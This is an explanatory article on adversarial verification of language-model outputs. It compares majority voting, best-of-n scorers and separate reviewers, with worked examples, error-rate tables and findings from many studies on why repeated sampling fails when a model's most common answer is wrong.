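# Adversarial verification: using a separate reviewer to catch errors that repeated sampling misses

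## Repeated sampling, majority votes and the reviewing role

Adversarial verification is a way to check the output of a large language model. One call to the model acts as the author and produces a candidate, which can be an answer with its reasoning, a proof, or a piece of code. A separate reviewer then looks for errors in the candidate and accepts or rejects it. The reviewer is often another call to a language model, sometimes to the same model that wrote the candidate.

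A simpler way to catch mistakes is to ask one model the same question many times and return its most common answer. This filters out occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time, and a reviewer may be worth adding to catch those.

### Why one model gives different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, the software should always pick the most likely token at temperature zero, while above zero the choice involves chance. Early tokens can matter a lot, because if a solution happens to open with the wrong equation, everything after it builds on that equation.

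Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model fully repeatable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the same sum can come out slightly differently when the chip adds its terms in another order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four small open models. Rounding differences shifted token probabilities noticeably when they lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all when they lay near 0 or 1, so the noise matters mostly where no single token dominates. A small shift can spread through a long answer. An analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab, excerpted by the programmer Willison (2025), traces most of the variation to server load, which keeps changing the size of the batches in which providers process requests.

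According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests with a non-default temperature fail on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

### What to do with many samples

This question is adapted from one in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A neighbour pays a girl nothing for the first four times she mows the lawn and 4 dollars for each time after that. How much does she earn if she mows it ten times? The right answer is 24 dollars.

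Suppose a model answers ten times. Six samples give 40 dollars (answer A), which is wrong because it counts all ten mowings as paid. Three give the right answer, 24 dollars (answer B), and one gives 28 dollars (answer C) because of a subtraction error. Strong models rarely miss a question this easy, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the same pattern on hard problems, where the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote.

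A majority vote over the ten samples returns answer A. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. It samples many responses in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, then counts only the final answers. The vote returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the two match and zero otherwise. The most common answer wins even without a majority, for example with four samples out of ten.

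The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. This held up well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where using 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method requires final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters much better than proofs.

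Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the whole sample. With the probabilities adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, practically the same as with a plain count. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong samples, so its confidence was little help in telling them apart.

Coverage is an easier standard for the same samples to meet. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves; papers on code call the same quantity pass@k or pass@n. The mowing question is covered, since three of its ten samples got it right. Four samples picked from those ten would cover it with probability 175/210, or 83%, because 35 of the 210 possible picks contain no right answer. If every sample is right with probability s, independently of the others,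 then n samples cover the question with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At s = 0.3 and n = 10, that is 97%.

Even when coverage is high, the final answer chosen from the samples can be wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a harder set of problems, Brown and colleagues saw coverage climb from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the better of their two ways of choosing a final answer, a vote or a trained scorer. Once a wrong answer is firmly established as the most common one for a question, more votes don't help. Agrawal and colleagues found the same kind of gap in small open models with only four samples. The best answer among the four beat the vote by 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on a subset of MATH and 18 on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. With larger models, the gap on GSM8K shrank to about 2 points.

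In some fields, software can pick out a correct answer from many samples, though most questions have no such checker. A test suite can check every program and a proof checker can check every formal proof, so one correct sample among hundreds is enough. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues that one model solved from 15.9% to 56% by allowing 250 attempts.

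Best-of-n replaces the majority vote with a scorer. The author writes n candidates, the scorer rates each, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. On the mowing question, this works only if one of the three B samples outscores all seven others. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that extra samples help only if the scorer's ranking correlates with correctness. With a weak scorer, a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that look convincing.

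How much a scorer helps depends on whether the majority vote is already right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a second model as scorer on questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number built from given ones, using the scorer cut the error rate from 24.7% with the majority vote to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it improved accuracy by about one percentage point overall. Where the majority was already right, the scorer gave no benefit on Countdown and made results worse on GSM8K, choosing the correct answer 92.7% of the time compared with 99.7% for the vote.

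### Trained verifiers

Separate checking of this kind slightly predates the majority vote. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. For this they built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They trained one model, the generator, to write solutions. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

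Cobbe and colleagues credit two other projects with ranking samples, an earlier one from 2020 on collaborative story writing and a concurrent paper in which a single model learned both to write and to rank solutions to maths problems. Their own design used separate networks for generating and ranking, so that the generator could stop training early, before its samples lost their variety.

The early verifiers had limits that later reviewers also had. The labels marked any solution that reached the right number as correct, even if its reasoning was flawed. Accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 solutions and then fell, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier could mistakenly rate highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking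 the argument.

### A reviewer that looks for errors

A trained verifier of this sort scores candidates, and one always ranks first, however low its score. In adversarial verification, the reviewer instead looks for what is wrong with a candidate and can block it, so possibly none will pass. The reviewer has a separate role from the author, with its own model call and instructions, even if the same model fills both roles. Nobody edits the candidate during the review.

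The method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) meets all four conditions. Several reviewers check the same finished proof for flaws in parallel, and one reported flaw is enough to reject it. The checker in Agrawal and colleagues' study is a borderline case. It marks each candidate as sound or flawed and can overturn the majority vote, but if it finds none sound, the system still returns the majority answer.

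Three related methods lack one part or another.

- In self-refinement the candidate does not stay fixed. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an output, comment on it and rewrite it in rounds, which helped on many tasks but gained at most 0.2 points on maths, where ChatGPT's comment in 94% of cases was that everything looked good.
- Debate gives a judge two sides to choose between. In the scheme of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate lifted human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, a benefit that weaker AI judges did not share.
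- A panel that votes has reviewers but no veto. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, asked several models to approve or reject each candidate and returned the one with the most approvals, so a lone reviewer who has found a real error can lose the count.

On the mowing question, a reviewer would read a sample that answers 40 dollars and look for the wrong step, no matter how many other samples give the same answer.

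### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | Right decision | False rejection |
| **Candidate is wrong** | False acceptance | Right decision |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. The two rates come from different rows of the table, so neither determines the other. Reporting only one is of little use, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

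Huang and colleagues report figures for a plain single review. GPT-5-mini read 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level proof problems that human experts had graded, and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones, a false rejection rate of 8.3%. The harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs caught was 0.768, which implies that the model caught about 66% of the wrong proofs.

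How far to trust an acceptance also depends on how many candidates were wrong to begin with. At these rates, if 90 of 100 proofs are wrong, the reviewer accepts about 31 wrong proofs and 9 correct ones.

The rates are reliable only if the grades are accurate. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected under a stricter procedure. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders missed.

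Papers differ on which class they call positive, so published figures need some care. In Cobbe et al., Huang et al. and Agrawal et al., a positive is a correct candidate, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Agrawal et al. report the false acceptance rate directly as the false positive rate, while in Huang et al. it is one minus the true negative rate. In bug finding, a positive usually means that the tool has reported a fault, so a false positive is a false alarm, which is a false rejection in the table above.

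## When the most common answer is wrong

Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to return the model's most common answer. This raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong.

### The limit of a majority vote

Suppose in the mowing example each sample gives 40 dollars with probability 0.6, the right answer of 24 dollars with probability 0.3, and 28 dollars with probability 0.1. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples with each answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, 40 dollars is almost certain to be the most common answer.

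Bay and Yearick state this for any question. Suppose that a single answer, a*, is the most likely to appear in a sample. As the number of samples, n, grows, the vote converges on a*, so its accuracy on that question tends to 1 if a* is right and to 0 if a* is wrong. Over a benchmark, accuracy tends to the share of questions on which a* is right. This share does not depend on n, and Bay and Yearick call it the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

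On the mowing question, coverage therefore rises with more samples while vote accuracy falls. Coverage reaches about 97% at ten samples. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 25% with three and about 15% with ten.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast the right answer loses its chance. If the most common answer has probability u and the right one has probability v, the right answer wins a vote over n samples with probability at most

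(1 − (√u − √v)²)ⁿ.

For u = 0.6 and v = 0.3, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.949, so each further sample lowers the bound by about 5%, and at 100 samples it is 0.5%. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the right answer led, the chance of voting giving a wrong result would shrink at the same rate, apart from a constant factor.

The right answer can also win the vote with far less than half of the samples, as long as the errors are spread across different wrong answers. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. The vote's accuracy levelled off at that rate after about 64 samples, while coverage rose to 88%.

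Benchmarks mix questions a model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as the vote includes more samples. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out which accuracy curves are possible for questions with two possible answers. In one of Liu's examples, a model has an 80% chance of being right on three fifths of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Average accuracy is 60% with a single sample and 63% with a vote over five, because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. On the harder questions, the model's chance of being right is closer to 50%, so voting changes accuracy more slowly, and it keeps falling after accuracy on the easier questions has nearly levelled off. The average then falls back towards 60%. Someone who tested only one, three and five samples would expect further gains.

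### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick also derive a limit on how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's accuracy. This limit does not affect which answer wins a vote, though the two limits are easy to confuse.

Suppose someone estimates a model's average accuracy s by sampling benchmark questions n times each. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, because some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same question. For a question picked at random, the share of right attempts then has variance

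s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With independent attempts, the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The n attempts are therefore worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number of samples can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. Survey researchers make the same correction when they interview several members of one household.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same question, at between 0.41 and 0.61 in the logs that Brown and colleagues released. With correlation that high, ten thousand attempts at one question measure benchmark accuracy about as precisely as two independent attempts, so the money would be better spent on more questions.

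This kind of correlation comes from differences between questions and does not explain why a vote fails on any one of them. When Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions on the same questions, they found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007 within a question. The wrong answer can win the vote on the mowing question even if the samples are independent, because each sample has a 60% chance of containing the same mistake.

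### How often the vote fails

Li and Long drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer was more common than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On most of these problems the right answer never appeared, so no way of choosing among the nine samples would have found it. For both models, the right answer appeared but was less common than a wrong one on 6.6% of all problems. Li and Long cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which may have inflated the error rates.

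Stronger models make fewer errors that voting can fix. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, sampling five answers per question. On 1,037 questions from older tests, voting raised the accuracy of the six strongest models by less than two percentage points each. Ku considers these gains too small to matter in practice and reports that when the models were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

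That reading seems to understate the benefit of voting a little. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of the 28 questions its first samples had missed without making any correct answers wrong. On a newer test of 77 questions, though, GPT-5 missed two and voting fixed neither.

A model can repeat an error even when the input changes. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. *MortarBench* attributes the great majority of errors to stable false beliefs, but the ratio alone cannot establish this. A model that guesses on hard questions would also get both versions wrong more often, and its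 two wrong answers could differ.

### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which every sample contains the same error. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. If the first answer was wrong but any sample differed from it in meaning, they called the error inconsistent. A higher temperature would presumably have made some of the self-consistent errors inconsistent.

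They then compared models of different sizes within two families, Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama (1 to 70 billion). On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well four kinds of detector separated right answers from each kind of error. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two datasets.

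| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in meaning among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. A detector that looks for disagreement finds none in such an error, while some right answers vary between samples and look more suspicious. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples and still got worse. Asking the model about its own answer is a simple form of review, and it also had more trouble with repeated errors. The trained classifier stayed well above chance, which suggests that these errors leave some trace inside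 the model.

### Hard science questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

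Both results can hold because a vote can gain more on one question than it can lose on another. Suppose a single sample is right with probability s. A large vote is almost always right if the right answer is the most common one, and almost always wrong if another answer is more common. Voting therefore raises accuracy by about 1 − s in the first case and lowers it by about s in the second. A right answer that trails another must have a probability below one half, so the loss stays below 50 percentage points. With four options, the leading answer can have a probability just above one quarter, so the gain can approach 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

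Before analysing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. It lowered accuracy on about 60% or more for both models. Llama's result is less surprising because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

A warning signal that takes little compute would be valuable here, because a system could then avoid voting where it does harm. Bahuguna first tried agreement among samples as the signal. If at least six of eight initial samples gave the same answer, the system returned it, and otherwise it took a vote over 64. For both models, accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64 samples. The rule saved about 30% of the samples or more, but it had little chance of improving accuracy, because an answer that wins six of the first eight samples will usually win the larger vote as well.

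Bahuguna also tried averaging entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token, over the whole response. A typical response had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the surrounding prose was. A rule based on this average did no better than using fixed numbers of samples.

Measuring confidence at the answer letter avoids that problem. In a new set of Qwen samples, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely one. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, its chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next. The answer was apparently fixed during the reasoning, before the model reached the letter.

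Across questions, very high confidence was somewhat more common in correct samples than in wrong ones. But choosing between competing answers means comparing samples for the same question, and there Bahuguna detected no difference. Bahuguna did not build a selection rule from this measure, so a more elaborate rule might still help.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Bahuguna's models were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines how such reasoning affects repeated errors. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without it, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. The full study has 74,944 samples from eight model settings, with eight samples per question on five benchmarks. Half come from the central comparison, which uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off.

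Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Seven of the ten mowing samples are wrong, with six giving 40 dollars and one giving 28, so their index is (6 × 5 + 1 × 0)/(7 × 6), or about 0.71. It would be 1 if all seven agreed and 0 if all seven differed.

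The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Questions with under half the samples right, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
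| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 21.4% → 15.0% |

The index also rose on all five benchmarks for the 32B model. Part of the rise could occur because reasoning fixes many errors, and the questions the model still gets wrong may be ones that tend to produce a particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions, by a median of 0.12. Five of the nine had fewer than 30 questions, so the main evidence is that the index rose in every comparison.

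Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves far fewer of them. Averaged over both models and all five benchmarks, the share of questions with under half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A vote can pick the wrong answer on these questions, although the right answer can still win some of them if the errors are spread across different answers.

On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points in the four settings with reasoning and 3.5 points in the four without, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to fix. Among questions the model mostly got right, the vote chose a wrong answer on at most 0.2% in any setting.

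On questions where at least one sample but fewer than half were right, the most common answer was right 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. This gap would appear if errors were more concentrated with reasoning, but one this size could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

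### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement among samples is some evidence that an answer is correct. In Althoubi's comparison of the Qwen3 models, right answers had higher agreement than wrong ones between 81% and 96% of the time. But even when agreement separates right answers from wrong ones well on average, many of the answers with the highest agreement can still be wrong.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. This differs from sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but here too a model can be consistently wrong. The results below count scores of at least 0.8 as high.

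| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| **Wrong answer** | 1,213 | 801 |

About 93% of the right answers were highly consistent, but so were 60% of the wrong ones. High consistency was therefore only about 1.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and it raised the odds of being right from 10.5 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Low consistency was much more informative, cutting the odds to about 2 to 1.

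A stricter threshold would have removed few of the consistent errors, because in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

The value of agreement also depends on the model and the subject. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, the older model gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in only 52% of those high-agreement cases, compared with 48% of all cases. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the most common answer was right in 72% of high-agreement cases, compared with 58% of all cases.

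The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding reran part of the test on 48 questions with fixed model versions. The repeated answers from gpt-4.1 again matched each other more often than those from gpt-4.1-mini, although each model was right on 48% of the questions.

In Bahuguna's data, Llama's most common answer was no more likely to be right when agreement was high. It was right 28.6% of the time when at least 75% of the samples agreed and 30.4% of the time when fewer than half did, though both groups were small. Qwen's most common answer was right more often when agreement was high, but still only 52.5% of the time.

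Drawing more samples does not solve the problem when the most common answer is wrong. It gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but a model that gives an answer 60% of the time will give it about 600 times in 1,000 whether the answer is right or wrong. Determining whether it is right requires information that the counts do not contain, such as whether the reasoning steps are valid.

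## Why a review can overturn the most common answer

In a vote, a wrong answer gains weight each time the model repeats it. A reviewer judges one candidate at a time and can reject each copy of the mistake, so the right answer may come out ahead even if it started behind. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Checking a candidate can be easier than producing one.
2. The reviewer sees the reasoning and not only the final answer.
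3. A reviewer in a fresh role is less committed to the candidate than its author is.
4. The reviewer rejects the common wrong answer often enough.

The outcome depends directly on the last premise. The other three are reasons to expect that premise to hold, but it can fail even if they are all true. A short calculation shows how often is "often enough".

### What one review does to the odds

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct before the review. The reviewer accepts a share β of the correct candidates and a share α of the wrong ones, so α is the false acceptance rate. Of all candidates, a share pβ are correct and pass, while a share (1 − p)α are wrong and pass. A candidate that has passed is therefore correct with probability

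pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

The result is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × β/α.

When a reviewer accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct are multiplied by β/α, where β is the fraction of correct candidates the reviewer accepts and α is the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. *Odds Law* (2026) uses this rule as the main tool in a theory of how to combine model calls. A reviewer that accepts correct and wrong candidates equally often leaves the odds unchanged. Since β is at most 1, the multiplier is at most 1/α. A reviewer that accepts 30% of wrong candidates can therefore improve the odds by a factor of at most 3.3, however well it recognises correct ones.

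Suppose a reviewer reads the ten mowing samples and accepts correct candidates 80% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time.

| Answer | Candidates | Acceptance rate | Expected number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 dollars (wrong) | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| B, 24 dollars (right) | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| C, 28 dollars (wrong) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Before the review, a randomly chosen candidate has a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. Among accepted candidates, the odds are 2.4 to 2.1, or a 53% chance. On average, more of the accepted candidates give B than A, so a vote among them favours the right answer.

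With only ten candidates, B can still lose. If the reviewer's verdicts are independent, B finishes ahead of A about 55% of the time, ties with it 25% and falls behind it 20%. More samples help B, although they made the vote on this question worse when there was no reviewer. In the long run, the reviewer accepts 24% of all samples as B (0.3 × 0.8) and 18% as A (0.6 × 0.3).

The advantage disappears if the reviewer accepts A more than 40% of the time, since 40% of six candidates is 2.4, the same as for B. In general, if the right answer has probability v and the common wrong answer has probability u, the right answer leads after the review only if

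(acceptance rate of the wrong answer) / (acceptance rate of the right answer) < v/u.

Here v/u is one half, so the reviewer must accept A at less than half the rate it accepts B. A low overall false acceptance rate does not guarantee this, because the most common wrong answer may be the most convincing. A reviewer that accepts A 42% of the time and always rejects C has an overall false acceptance rate of 36% on these candidates, but A still leads B by 2.52 to 2.4.

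These rates are not far-fetched. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rates on olympiad proofs, about 92% and 34%, give the same multiplier of 2.7.

*Odds Law* assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the author's, given whether the candidate is correct. For a single review, dependence between their errors matters only if the rates were measured on the wrong population. The formula works as it stands if α is measured on this author's own mistakes, but α may come out much too low if it is measured on another model's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) finds that correlation distorts the formula only when the formula is extended to several reviews in a row.

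A review can't select the right answer if none of the samples contains it. In Li and Long's test, the right answer was among the nine samples on fewer than a quarter of the problems where a wrong answer was the most common. A review could have overturned the vote in favor of the right answer only on those problems. On the rest, it could at best have rejected every answer.

### Checking and solving

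For some tasks, checking is easier than solving. Someone colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour may have to try many combinations, but a checker only has to look at each connection once. The difference is much smaller for the mowing question. The reviewer has to notice that the calculation ignores the four unpaid mowings, which is also the one thing the author had to notice.

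Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, question whether such gaps matter to a language model. The classical argument is about the number of steps an algorithm needs. They argue that this number has little to do with how well a model performs if the model is mostly retrieving something similar to what it saw in training.

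One study tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, planning problems, and the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate query asked GPT-4 to review it. If the reviewer rejected the solution, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. On most of the tasks, this produced worse results than a single attempt, mainly because the reviewer rejected so many valid solutions.

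Replacing the GPT-4 reviewer with an exact checking program brought large gains. Most of these gains remained when the program gave no feedback and the system repeated the original prompt until a solution passed, so the accuracy of the verdict mattered far more than the content of the criticism.

This is good evidence that a check that is easy in theory may not be easy for a model. It also shows that a separate call is not enough, since GPT-4 had one. It is less clear how far this applies to later models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and did not reason at length before answering.

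How well a model checks solutions also seems to depend on how well it solves problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) covers 37 models and nine datasets. Among the 21 models that were trained further after initial text prediction, those that solved more problems were also better at verifying solutions. If a problem is far too hard for a model to solve, the model will probably review solutions to it badly too.

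How a solution is written also affects how easily a reviewer can check it. Brown and colleagues point out that if a model produced nonsensical reasoning and then guessed the right number, checking its solution might be no easier than solving the problem from scratch. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that free-flowing step-by-step reasoning helps a model find an answer but is harder to verify than a conventional proof. They therefore had the reviewer rewrite candidate solutions as theorems, lemmas and proofs before judging them.

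### Reading the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also give a real case of a review overturning the vote. The problem, from the 2024 AIME competition, was to count the triples of nonnegative integers that satisfy two equations. In 200 solutions they drew from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times and the right answer, 601, appeared once.

The same model then judged each solution repeatedly, and each solution's score was the share of favourable verdicts. The solution with the answer 601 scored 0.98, while none of the 124 solutions with the answer 1 scored above 0.36. The second-highest score was 0.76, for a solution with another wrong answer, 6. Counting final answers gives the single 601 almost no weight, but the reviewer could read the whole argument behind it.

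On all four benchmarks, selecting the highest-scoring solution, with head-to-head comparisons to settle near ties, did better than voting. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Reviewer's choice from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 120 | 135 |
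| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the AIME result in particular could easily have differed by a question or two. The reviewing also took a lot of compute, since 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions is 10,000 checks per question. Using that much compute for voting instead would have achieved little, because on AIME a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

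The competition problem also shows the limits of a single accept-or-reject review. Because the right answer was outnumbered 124 to 1, the reviewer would have to accept the common wrong answer less than 0.8% of the time for the right one to lead among accepted solutions. If the 124 solutions typically scored near 0.36, one review of each would accept about 45 of them, and a vote among the accepted solutions would still choose the wrong answer, 1. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by averaging many verdicts and then ignoring how many solutions shared each answer.

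On questions where the vote was wrong but at least one sample was right, the reviewer picked a right one more often as the pool grew. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with a careful argument, which is easier to recognise as correct. Cobbe and colleagues saw the opposite with their trained verifier, but only beyond 400 solutions, twice the maximum in Zhao and colleagues' study.

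### Can a model check its own work?

A well-known result that models cannot correct themselves challenges the idea that a fresh role helps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

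The wording of the prompt caused part of the damage. In one prompt, the experimenters instructed the model to find the problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. A neutral prompt, worded to allow that the answer might be right or wrong, did less harm but still lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 90.0% over two rounds. The models could fix some of their mistakes but could not identify which answers needed fixing. When the experimenters used the true answers to stop the models from changing anything that was already right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

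These experiments tested revising answers, which is riskier than rejecting them. At 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 had about 21 right answers it could make wrong for every wrong one it could fix. A reviewer that wrongly rejects one of several correct candidates does much less harm, because the others are still available.

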